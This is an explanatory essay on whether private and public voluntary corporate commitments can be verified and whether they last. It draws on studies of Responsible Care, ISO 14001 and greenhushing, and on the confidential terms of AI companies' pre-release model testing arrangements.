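# Private and Public Voluntary Commitments: Whether They Can Be Verified and Whether They Last

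## What does it mean to make a commitment in private or in public?

A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to meet a standard that the law does not require. A chemical manufacturer may promise to release less toxic waste than the law allows, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may promise to let outsiders test a new model before it goes on sale. A company can make such a promise alone or by joining a voluntary programme, which is a set of rules that companies choose to follow. Trade associations, governments and campaigning groups all run such programmes.

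According to *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash's (2013) review of research on environmental programmes, such programmes began in Japan in the 1950s and spread worldwide in the 1990s. The most popular is ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. About 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had adopted it by 2010.

"Voluntary" means only that the state does not compel anyone to join; customers and competitors may still press companies hard to do so. In 1989 the trade association of the large US chemical makers, now called the American Chemistry Council, made its programme, Responsible Care, a condition of membership, so a company that disliked the rules had to leave the association to escape them. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* recounts that in 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to obtain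 ISO 14001 certificates.

### Why companies join

Following a programme's rules costs money, so a company needs a reason to join. Potoski and Prakash find one in the economic theory of clubs. Membership gives a company a good name that non-members cannot use, and one member's use of it does not leave less for the others. Membership is somewhat more believable than a company's praise of its own conduct. Outsiders often cannot observe that conduct, and the company can go back on its word whenever it likes, but a single member would find it harder to change the programme's rules.

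Another reason is fear of regulation, which *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes as the most obvious one. An industry may avoid a costlier law if it can persuade legislators that it polices itself.

Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share prices of other chemical companies fell along with Union Carbide's. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry dropped from 30% to 14%. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* cites industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. A careful company could do little about this alone, and the industry responded jointly with Responsible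 Care.

These motives call for different audiences. A company that hopes to win customers through its membership needs those customers to know about it. A company that wants to prevent a law may only need a few officials to know. An industry trying to repair its reputation has to publicise the programme, but not necessarily the list of members. So companies may not all want their promises made public.

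### Four things that can be secret

A public pledge is a promise whose maker and text anyone can see. For example, President Trump posted the text and signatures of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence when six companies signed it in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A private commitment is a promise whose existence or terms are known only to the company and a few chosen parties, such as a government, a trade body or the company's peers.

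That definition still leaves "private" ambiguous. The word can refer to who has joined, what they promised, what they then did, or what any check found, and a programme may be open about some of these and closed about others. The table classifies four cases on these points. The two AI cases come from the US government's voluntary review of new models, whose terms are confidential and whose participants need not identify themselves, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

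| Case | Who joined | What they promised | What they did | What a check found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public pledge: a company publishes its promise, its yearly results and its auditor's report | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Public membership, confidential audits: Responsible Care around 2000 | Public | Public | Partly public | Secret unless the company shares it |
| Known programme, secret terms: OpenAI's submission of its Astra model for US review in 2026 | Public, because OpenAI's chief executive said so | Secret | Only what OpenAI or the government discloses | Secret unless OpenAI or the government releases it |
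| Fully silent membership: a company enters such a review and neither side mentions it | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |

In Responsible Care, different information was open to different people. Anyone could read the codes, but Nash reports that in the early years only a consultant who added up the results for the whole membership knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the association's board decided to show the names of lagging companies to one of its committees. Members could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to review their management systems, and about half had done so by July 2000. The company under review owned the report, and its managers decided who could read it.

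The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members deliver what the chemical makers produce, was stricter with its members and just as discreet. It required outside audits and expelled nine companies that refused an on-site visit. It announced that it had expelled companies but would not name them. Customers could therefore learn that the association enforced its rules, but not against which suppliers.

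Pledges that are public in all four columns seem to be rare. When Nash wrote, no US trade association required its members to publish the results of their reviews. The safety commitments that 16 AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards had named signers and a published text. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that, except for one commitment on public reporting, they included no means for the public to learn how the companies had acted on them. For the other commitments, the public depended largely on what each company chose to reveal.

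### Whether a promise exists, what it says, and whether the company kept it

Arguments about broken promises often fail to separate whether a promise exists, what the company promised, and whether it kept the promise. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

Showing that a company made a promise requires something from the company itself, such as a signature, a statement or an entry on a membership list. Somebody else's announcement is weaker evidence. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that governments and leading AI companies would work together to test new models before release. The following year the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy organisation, relayed a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given its models to the British government's testing institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta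 had not. Those three companies may have broken a promise, but the detailed terms never became public, and it is hard to tell from a politician's summary whether the companies had promised access to every new model, to some of them, or only to talk about it.

The text of a promise does not always make clear what would count as keeping it. Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Almost all of these concerned what companies should set up rather than what they should achieve. Members had to pursue an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but the code gave no figure. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this requirement by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. With a requirement this loose, it would be very difficult to catch a company breaking it.

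Judging whether a company kept its commitment depends a good deal on how closely someone examines its conduct. Nash contrasts two kinds of inspection of chemical distributors. In an ordinary inspection, the inspector confirmed that the company had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks. Several large chemical makers thought this was too little and negotiated a further inspection, in which the inspector described how workers actually unloaded the chemicals. Nash also ranks industry codes by how far members must go to show good faith. The least demanding codes require members only to declare a commitment. More demanding codes require them to adopt policies, set targets and submit to audits, and the most demanding require them to publish their results.

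King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care is a useful model because it has separate evidence for each question. The association supplied its membership records, and the codes were public. For conduct, the researchers used the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government database. Factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to it every year, whether or not their owners belong to the programme. This let the researchers compare 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996.

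Raw tonnage would have misled them, since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. So for each facility *i* in year *t* they computed a weighted total:

E(i,t) = Σ w(c) × e(c,i,t)

Here e is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that the facility released, and the weight w is one divided by the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency reporting. For arsenic the trigger is one pound and for isopropyl alcohol 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a facility of that size in that branch of the industry would normally emit, E*(i,t), and took the difference:

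RE(i,t) = E(i,t) − E*(i,t)

A positive score means a plant is dirtier than expected for its size and products. King and Lenox averaged these scores across each company's plants to test whether members improved faster than non-members, and found no evidence that they did.

This evidence is good but imperfect, because the factories report the figures themselves, though they are legally required to do so. The codes also didn't specify how large the reductions should be, so the comparison can show that joining was not associated with faster improvement, but not that any particular member broke its promise.

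Without a source like the inventory, even a legislature may be unable to find out whether a company kept its word. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the testing institute the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

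### How promises go wrong out of sight

Monitoring means gathering information about what a company does after it makes a promise. Verification means establishing whether the company kept the promise, using evidence it does not solely control. If a friend has sworn off cigarettes, calling every Sunday to ask how it is going is monitoring, and a laboratory test for nicotine in the friend's blood can verify the answer. Responsible Care began with something close to the Sunday call, in that companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a form signed by the chief executive.

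Closer checking is expensive, and the members usually bear the cost. *Regulation by Reputation*, a study of programmes that charities join to show that they are well run, explains that the programmes include monitoring because outsiders cannot fully observe what members do, and that this monitoring makes membership more expensive. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, disclosure and penalties as the available tools. Audits and penalties can be kept private, but disclosure is public by nature.

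Moral hazard is the temptation to do less than one promised because others cannot see what one does. A decorator who has agreed to apply two coats of paint may apply only one if the owner is away. Members of a voluntary programme can face the same temptation, because they gain a good reputation by joining but still have to spend money to do what they promised.

Adverse selection happens earlier, when companies decide whether to join. A programme attracts the companies least able or willing to meet its standard, because outsiders cannot tell them apart from the rest. If anyone could pick up a free "careful driver" bumper sticker, reckless drivers would gain the most from it, and once enough of them had one, it would be of no use to careful drivers. King and Lenox describe the same danger in industry, where poor performers may join a programme to hide among better ones.

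Free riding is enjoying a benefit without helping to provide it. If neighbours pay to have their street cleared of snow, a household that paid nothing can use the same clear pavement. In a voluntary programme, the free rider is a company that doesn't join but still benefits when the industry's reputation improves. Some writers also use the term for members who join and then shirk, but the two are better kept separate because the remedies differ. An association can expel a member that shirks, but it has much less power over a company that never joined. Lenox notes that competition law in the United States forbids members to act together against such a company.

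If the list of members is secret, an outsider who sees a dirty factory cannot tell whether its owner broke a promise or never made one.

### Two claims to test

The common-sense claim that private commitments cannot be verified is probably too strong if it means that nobody can verify them. The US nuclear industry, for example, has its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that assesses power plants. King and Lenox report that it has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The claim is far more plausible if it means only that the public cannot verify private commitments, but that leaves open how much a check is worth to people who never see it.

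The other claim is that public pledges tend to stick, meaning that the company leaves the pledge in force and does what it says. A company can fail by ignoring a pledge that stays on its website, or by rewriting the pledge to suit what it was going to do anyway. Potoski and Prakash warn of the second danger in programmes too, where the organisers may earn a reputation for strict standards and then quietly relax them. People usually expect a public pledge to hold because breaking it in front of an audience would hurt the company. This requires an audience that can notice the breach, and the White House commitments of 2023 did little to help the public do so.

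Even a long history of kept public pledges would not prove the second claim, because companies may publicise mainly the promises they already intend to keep. In that case, the publicity did not cause them to keep those promises. Comparing public pledges with private ones would test this, but a failed private promise often leaves no record.

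## What goes wrong when outsiders do not know who has joined?

Most of the case against secret membership is theoretical, because private promises that fail leave few records. It comes from the theory of clubs, which James Buchanan developed in 1965 and Potoski and Prakash apply to voluntary programmes.

Members of a voluntary programme earn their shared good reputation mainly by doing what the programme requires, rather than by paying fees as golf club members do. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, cite an estimate of $25,000 to over $100,000 for a single facility to set up the management system that ISO 14001 requires and have an outsider audit it. They also interviewed managers of certified plants, one of whom flew an ISO 14001 flag at the plant. A company that joined secretly would have the same expenses but could not use its membership to improve its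 reputation.

A firm that joins without telling outsiders might still benefit if a programme such as Responsible Care improves the standing of the whole industry, but it would have shared in that goodwill without joining. It cannot use the benefit it paid for, which is the ability to distinguish itself from non-members.

### What a silent member has to lose

A company that gains little from membership also has little to lose by cheating. Suppose it saves C by ignoring its promise, an inspector catches it with probability q, and detection costs it L. If it cares only about money, it keeps the promise when

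q × L > C

Suppose a promise costs 10 to keep and a member that breaks it has a 20% chance of being caught. A public member that would lose 60 in sales and goodwill if caught faces an expected loss of 12, which is more than 10, so it complies. A silent member might lose only 5, perhaps because the few officials who know about the promise would trust it less. Its expected loss is 1, so it cheats. Better inspections would not make it comply, because even if it were certain to be caught, it would lose 5 and save 10 by cheating.

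| Member | Loss if caught | Expected loss at 10% detection | Expected loss at 20% detection | Expected loss at 100% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 60 | 6: cheats | 12: complies | 60: complies |
| Silent | 5 | 0.5: cheats | 1: cheats | 5: cheats |

These numbers are only illustrative, but in this example public membership is not enough by itself. With a 10% chance of detection, the public member also cheats. A silent member may sometimes comply. At 20% detection, it would keep a promise that cost less than 1. If a government that knew about the secret promise could cancel a contract worth 60, the silent member would have as much reason to comply as the public one. The loss from being caught depends on how much the people who know about the promise can hurt the company, and secrecy usually means that few people know.

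Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in a paper that is also called *Green Clubs*, show where a figure like 60 could come from. In their model, customers cannot see how a company makes its goods, but they will pay more for goods that carry the programme's label. The programme permanently expels any member that it catches cheating, so a cheat risks all the extra profit that the label would have earned it in future. Call this profit R a year, after all the costs of membership, and the interest rate r. The lost profits are then worth R/r today. With R at 6 and r at 10%, that comes to 60. If inspections take place at the end of each year, so that a cheat keeps what it saved that year, the condition for honesty works out as

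q × R/r ≥ C

A member earns nothing from the label if customers cannot see it. It would still bear the costs of membership, so in this model its R would be negative, and it would need some other reason to join.

Expulsion may be the only penalty available to a voluntary programme. Van 't Veld and Kotchen, citing work by Lenox and Nash, note that a member can escape any other punishment by leaving. But expelling a member changes very little if nobody outside knew that it belonged.

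Van 't Veld and Kotchen also compare customers who learn about expulsions with customers who do not, which is the closest their theory comes to secret membership. Suppose any company may join and inspections miss some cheats. Beyond a certain size, the programme costs more per member to run, so membership becomes less profitable, until the threat of expulsion no longer deters anyone. If customers cannot see expulsions, companies keep joining past that point, because they can cheat and still hope to sell under the label. Sensible customers expect this and refuse to pay extra. The programme then works only if its inspectors catch every cheat or its organisers can limit the number of members.

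If customers do see expulsions, companies stop joining sooner, because they know that one more member would lead the others to cheat and that customers would abandon the label once the expulsions began. Imperfect inspections can then be good enough. The chemical distributors' association that announced its expulsions without naming the companies falls between visible and hidden expulsions, since customers could at least have noticed many expulsions at once.

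### Claiming membership only when it helps

Unlike a public member, a silent member can reveal its membership when that helps and deny it or say nothing when it hurts. King and Lenox point out that a company accused of environmental damage can cite its membership to show that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. A public member can do this too, but its critics can also hold the programme's code against it. A silent member can use the same defence and avoid that criticism, as long as the organisers keep its membership secret. A developer could do the same in the US government's review of new AI models, where participants need not identify themselves.

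Selective disclosure also distorts the programme's record. If ten companies join without announcing it, and only the six that keep their promises later come forward, the public sees a programme with six members and no failures. People who realise that companies choose when to speak will trust these disclosures less, and the six companies will get less credit than they deserve.

Sometimes members do not know who else has joined either, so they cannot discipline one another. Lenox gives older examples of groups that policed themselves. In some New England lobstering communities, fishermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised merchants who broke their commercial code. Neither punishment works unless people know who the offender is. Responsible Care used a gentler method. Its association held meetings where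 leading companies could find the lagging ones and put pressure on them. That also requires a list of members, though the list does not have to be public.

Secrecy also makes free riders hard to spot. A company that never joined can hint that it is a silent member, and its competitors cannot prove otherwise. This could give companies less reason to join. Lenox describes a model by Segerson and Dawson in which some companies join despite free riders because they fear that the programme would otherwise collapse and lead to costlier regulation. To judge that risk, a company needs at least a rough idea of how many others have joined. Organisers could publish the number of members without their names, but this would not help anyone identify the free riders.

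### Does secrecy keep out companies that join for show?

A reasonable counterargument is that a company has no reason to join for show if nobody is watching. Programmes that offer publicity but check nothing make it easy to join for show. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Coglianese and Nash (2008) explain in *Government Clubs* that a company could join by writing a short letter promising to reduce at least one of the chemicals by any amount. The agency sent every company the same certificate of appreciation and did not try to check whether it followed through. For up to 40% of the companies, the agency could not quantify the promised reduction.

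If the agency had sent no certificates and told nobody who had joined, a company that wanted only the certificate would have had no reason to join. The companies that still joined would presumably have been interested in the programme itself or have meant to cut their emissions anyway. On this view, the calculation above overestimates how much silent members would cheat, because it assumes they are as tempted as anyone else, when secrecy would already have deterred the companies most tempted to cheat.

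This argument is less convincing if a company has other reasons to join. If a secret promise can persuade officials to drop a planned law, a company can still join just to impress them. Being able to reveal its membership later also restores some of the reward for joining.

Organisers can also screen out bad members without keeping the good ones secret. The agency's later Performance Track programme had demanding entry requirements and gave its members benefits including a low priority for routine inspections. After eight years it had about 550 facilities, whereas about 1,300 had joined 33/50. Coglianese and Nash found that across the agency's programmes, larger rewards went with stricter screening and fewer members. Strict entry rules therefore mean fewer members, but they leave those members with a reputation to lose, so they seem better than secrecy in most cases.

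### What happened when the members were known but the checks were weak

The main studies of how voluntary programmes perform cover programmes whose members outsiders could identify, including Responsible Care and ISO 14001. They therefore test the effect of weak checking, not of secret membership. They are still relevant because they show whether companies take advantage of a low chance of detection even when people know they have made a promise.

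Responsible Care had weak checks on compliance. Companies graded themselves, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox found that about 130 of the roughly 1,500 companies in their data belonged in 1990. Members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other companies. The researchers measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Members also polluted more, allowing for the size of their plants and what they produced.

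This could be adverse selection, but the association had imposed Responsible Care on its existing members, so many of the companies in the 1990 group had probably joined before there was a programme they could use as cover. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than companies that stayed out, which supports the theory, but so were the companies that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

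King and Lenox found that members improved no faster than non-members. In a direct comparison, members improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. However, this control can only detect an effect from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. It is safer to conclude that membership did not help than that it did harm.

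King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than in 1987–1989, while members cut theirs only about 2 points faster. They suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to the companies that had not joined. If they are right, outsiders' knowledge of who had joined affected how companies behaved, mainly those outside the programme, and a secret list could not have had this effect.

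Companies that join may differ from the rest in ways the data do not record. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this by using factors that make a company more likely to join but should not affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join but should not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Since pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, this would cancel out nearly four years of that decline.

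That estimate depends on the questionable assumption that a company does not learn from cleaning up one plant how to clean up another more cheaply. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average change in pollution relative to a plant's size. It found an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. Again, the lack of a benefit is better established than the size of the harm.

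The programme did better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that Responsible Care improved members' safety performance. One possible reason is that unsafe plants were much more likely to be detected than dirty ones, because people nearby notice an explosion but would need statistical analysis to tell that a plant emits more than others of its size. But accidents also destroy equipment and stop production, so companies had reasons to prevent them even if no one was watching.

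Weak checking may not have been the only problem. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) used ten years of data from the chemical industry to examine why companies stay in such programmes. The evidence was consistent with companies staying to preserve an institution that benefited the whole industry, rather than to gain a benefit reserved for members. This is hard to reconcile with club theory. If members of Responsible Care got little that non-members lacked, even a publicly known member had little to lose from expulsion, and better inspections alone might not have changed its behaviour.

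The association's later reforms offer a partial test. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the association required members to obtain third-party certification.

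In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared how accidents changed after 2005 at members' and non-members' facilities. They used data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, and if members were already safer, certification had fewer accidents to prevent. Still, the result is a reason not to expect too much from auditors. An audit raises the chance of detection only if the auditor examines the conduct that matters, and it deters nobody unless failing it has consequences.

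Potoski and Prakash cite Lenox and Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade association programmes as showing that some programmes attract environmental leaders and others attract laggards. Responsible Care is therefore not a reliable guide to every voluntary programme. The risk of attracting poor performers depends on how a programme works, and organisers can reduce it.

ISO 14001, whose certified members undergo outside audits every year, seems to have had better results. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US facilities subject to air pollution rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. In 2000 and 2001, regulators listed the certified facilities as breaking the rules in an average of 11.4% of months, compared with 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year.

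A simple comparison like this could mislead, because facilities that were never or always in violation were less likely to join than those in between. Potoski and Prakash therefore estimated how likely each facility was to join, given its size, past violations, government inspections and other characteristics, and adjusted the comparison for this. They concluded that joining reduced the time a facility spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

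Most of that benefit appears only after the adjustment, so the finding depends heavily on whether the adjustment is right. The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its record with regulators only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that US air pollution rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than limit how much a facility emits. They also got similar results with several other statistical methods. However, they did not know which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, and those programmes may explain some of the benefit.

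Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that the outside audit helped to prevent deliberate shirking. This would explain why ISO 14001 succeeded where the early Responsible Care programme failed, but the ISO 14001 study measured whether facilities obeyed the law, while the Responsible Care studies measured the amount of pollution, much of which may have been legal. Government inspectors could punish facilities that broke the law, so those in the ISO 14001 study may have faced both a higher chance of detection and a larger loss if caught.

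Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes often use third parties to check their members, and that they rely on pressure from campaigning groups or the threat of regulation to discipline them. A secret programme could hire the same auditors as a public one, but campaigners cannot punish a company for breaking a promise they don't know about.

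## Why would a company hide a commitment it keeps?

Keeping a commitment costs money, so a company that keeps one seems to have good reason to say so. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that in some markets nearly every company would disclose what it does, because customers would assume the worst of any company that kept quiet. Economists call this the unravelling argument. It is the best reason to treat silence as a bad sign, but its assumptions often don't hold for voluntary commitments.

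*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. So even a monopolist who will never meet these buyers again does best to state the true number.

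The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have promised to cut their pollution. Alder has kept its promise in full, Birch has kept most of it and Cedar has done very little. Customers who knew this would pay 90 for Alder's goods, 60 for Birch's and 30 for Cedar's. If all three stay silent, customers cannot tell them apart and pay the average, 60. Alder can get 90 by publishing its results. Customers then know that the silent companies are Birch and Cedar, and offer them 45 each, so Birch publishes too. Cedar is now the only silent company, so customers know it has done very little and pay 30 for its goods.

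In Milgrom's model in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman can withhold facts but not misstate them. Customers adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" if communication costs nothing and they can detect that the salesman is withholding something.

### Where the argument fails

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind unravelling and point out that the failure of any one of them could stop it. The most obvious is that disclosure is free. Suppose each company has to pay 20 for an audit before customers will believe its results. Alder still publishes, because it has 70 left after paying for the audit. Birch has kept most of its promise but doesn't publish, because it would have only 40 left, which is less than the 45 it gets by staying silent alongside Cedar.

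Now suppose publishing would also reveal a production method to Alder's competitors, which raises Alder's cost of publishing to 50. Alder would keep only 40 if it published, so it stays silent as well, and all three companies sell at the average price.

| Cost of disclosure | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Publishes, keeps 90 | Publishes, keeps 60 | Silent, gets 30 |
| 20 for each company | Publishes, keeps 70 | Silent, gets 45 | Silent, gets 45 |
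| 50 for Alder, 20 for the others | Silent, gets 60 | Silent, gets 60 | Silent, gets 60 |

In general, a company publishes when

x − c ≥ P

where x is what customers would pay if they knew the truth, c is the cost of disclosure and P is what they pay for the goods of a silent company. P is itself the average value of the companies that stay silent.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, study what happens when only the company knows c, which covers anything that makes disclosure unattractive, including lawsuits and the reactions of competitors and regulators. A customer who hears nothing from Alder then cannot tell whether it has little to show or is silent because disclosure would do it too much harm. Bertomeu and colleagues tested the model on managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings and estimated that the costs were high on average and varied widely. Earnings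 forecasts differ greatly from pollution promises, but it would be surprising if outsiders could judge the costs of disclosing a commitment more easily.

Unravelling also requires outsiders to know that the company has something to disclose, as Grossman's buyers do because they can see the box. In economist Ronald Dye's 1985 model, which Bertomeu and colleagues treat as a special case of their own, a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news. Secret membership creates the same ambiguity, because a silent member looks like a company that never joined.

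Even when people know that a company is withholding something, they may not be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which some participants knew a piece of information and could choose whether to reveal it to others. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. The participants who withheld bad news mostly predicted this correctly. If customers are this trusting, silence hurts a company less than the theory implies, so the company needs less of a reason to stay silent.

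Two more exceptions in Dranove and Jin's review matter for voluntary programmes. Disclosure can hurt a whole industry, which is why even the makers of less harmful cigarettes did not want to publicise the long-term harm of smoking. A company with good results this year may also worry that publishing them will make people expect it to publish next year's, which could be worse.

### Fear of looking like a hypocrite

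Good news sometimes makes people angrier, but all these models assume that a good result helps a company once people believe it. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) examined why some companies did not mention that they had earned a place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a prominent certification for leaders in sustainability.

They searched the sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory disclosures of the index's members from its launch in 1999 to 2014 to see whether the companies had promoted their membership. In an article for LSE Business Review, they report that 15% of members did so in 1999 and 78% in 2014, an increase they attribute to the index becoming better known. Even in 2014, about one member in five did not publicise a membership it had already earned.

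Companies that had recently suffered an environmental embarrassment, such as an oil spill or a lawsuit, were less likely to publicise their membership. The chip maker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) belonged to the index for 14 consecutive years and announced it in its annual sustainability report in all but two. In those two years, AMD faced a lawsuit over its plan to build a corporate campus in an environmentally sensitive area, and publicising its membership would have made it easy for critics to contrast the membership with the plan.

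Carlos and Lewis found that companies withheld their certification status when a threat to their reputation seemed to contradict what the certification implied about them. The effect was stronger for companies that already had a good environmental reputation, and where audiences understood and valued the certification. A good reputation may help keep a company honest, as club theory predicts, but it also made these companies more reluctant to talk about what they had achieved.

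Lawsuits and oil spills do not happen to companies at random, so other explanations are possible. AMD's lawyers, for example, may have advised it to say as little as possible about the environment during the case. But that would not easily explain why companies with better reputations were more cautious. Fear of hypocrisy explains this better. Being in the index also doesn't show that a company kept any particular promise, because inclusion is based on a judgement of its overall record. AMD, for instance, could have deserved its place even if it chose a bad site for its campus.

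Carlos and Lewis could identify the silent companies only because they knew from another source who belonged to the index. Nobody could run the same study on a programme with a secret list of members.

### Customers who dislike the promise

Some Californian winemakers had a different reason for hiding their environmental certificates. They feared that customers would take the label as a sign of poor wine. Two-thirds of certified wineries left it off their bottles, even though certifying grapes as organically grown takes several years and adds an estimated 10–15% to a vineyard's costs during that time, according to Food Quality & Safety.

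In *Eco-Labeling Strategies*, Delmas and Grant (2008) treated getting the certificate and printing the label as separate decisions. Their data, described in UCLA's *For California vintners, it's not easy being green*, covered 13,426 wines from 1,495 wineries, with vintages from 1998 to 2005. According to the abstract of their published study, certification was associated with a higher price, but the label was not. They suggest that certification may improve the wine itself or the winery's standing in the trade.

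A company that keeps its membership of a programme quiet can still gain from joining. A winery can profit from a certificate its customers never see if the work it did to get the certificate improves its wine. That gives it a reason to keep its promise that doesn't depend on anyone catching it. This reason is weak for promises that bring the company no such benefit, as may be the case with many promises to reduce pollution.

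IKEA's timber is a more doubtful example. Carlos and Lewis say the company bought certified timber for years without advertising it on its boxes or in its catalogue. But the timber trade journal TTJ relayed a report in The Times that only 16% of IKEA's wood was certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, against a target of 30% by 2009. An IKEA representative put the figure at 23.6% of its solid wood and blamed the shortfall on limited supply and growing demand. The Times also claimed that six employees had told undercover reporters that all of IKEA's wood products used certified timber.

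Given these figures, the catalogue may have been accurate in not mentioning certification, since most of the wood had none. IKEA now states publicly that it uses only certified or recycled wood, a goal it says it reached in 2020. It seems to have become more open when it had a better result to announce, as the unravelling argument predicts.

### Politics, secrets and the law

A company may also fear punishment for keeping its promise. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the year of greenhushing* (2025) describes a reporter who wanted to write about a large US company's fleet of electric vehicles. The company was still running the vehicles, but an employee refused, saying, "Trump hates EVs. We don't want a target on our backs." Publicity normally makes a promise harder to abandon, but this company expected the president to dislike the promise itself.

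Lawsuits over misleading claims can have a similar effect. In 2024 a Dutch court ruled that 15 of the 19 environmental statements it assessed from the airline KLM were misleading, according to ESG Today's *When Companies Go Quiet*. Companies with accurate claims should have less to fear, but they may still say nothing to avoid paying for a defence.

Trade secrets are a legitimate reason to withhold some details. In *Why Companies Might Under-Communicate their Efforts for Sustainable Development*, Falchi, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2022) mention an Asian factory that uses one litre of water to make a pair of jeans but doesn't advertise it. A pair of Levi's takes an estimated 347 litres. Such a factory might fear that competitors would copy its method. Falchi and colleagues doubt that this fear explains much, because competitors often already know each other's processes and the silent companies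 mainly keep quiet towards their customers. Trade secrecy is also a better reason to hide the method than the result, since the factory could announce how much water it uses without explaining how.

Security can justify secrecy on similar grounds. A chemical company that promises to protect its plants from attack, as Responsible Care's later security programme required, would be foolish to publish a list of their weak points. For the same reason, a government could withhold the details of how it tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But an attacker would probably gain little from learning only that a company had joined a programme or passed an inspection.

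Competition law is a weaker excuse. Companies that exchange detailed plans, such as product release dates, risk being suspected of running a cartel. But keeping an agreement secret does not make it legal, and would probably make the authorities more suspicious. The risk can explain why a company withholds some information from its competitors, but not why it would hide a lawful promise from everyone.

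Some companies may have no strategic reason for their silence. Falchi and colleagues suggest that a company may not realise that its achievement is worth announcing, or may value it for its own sake. They note that Toyota's European factories had sent no waste to landfill for several years while the company said relatively little about it. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

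### Are companies keeping climate goals and no longer talking about them?

Commentators call it "greenhushing" when a company hides a climate commitment it keeps. Good recent evidence shows that many companies have kept their climate goals, but there is much less evidence that they have become quieter about them.

In September 2025 a Harvard researcher and an independent consultant published a survey of 75 companies. The survey, cited by Trellis, found that 85% had maintained or expanded their sustainability programmes. According to a summary by illuminem, only 13% had retreated from their climate commitments, and companies were increasingly working out of public view. The accounting firm PwC analysed about 4,000 companies that reported climate commitments in 2024 to CDP, a non-profit that collects such reports. It found that 16% had weakened their goals, 47% had kept them and 37% had made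 them more ambitious, according to The Straits Times.

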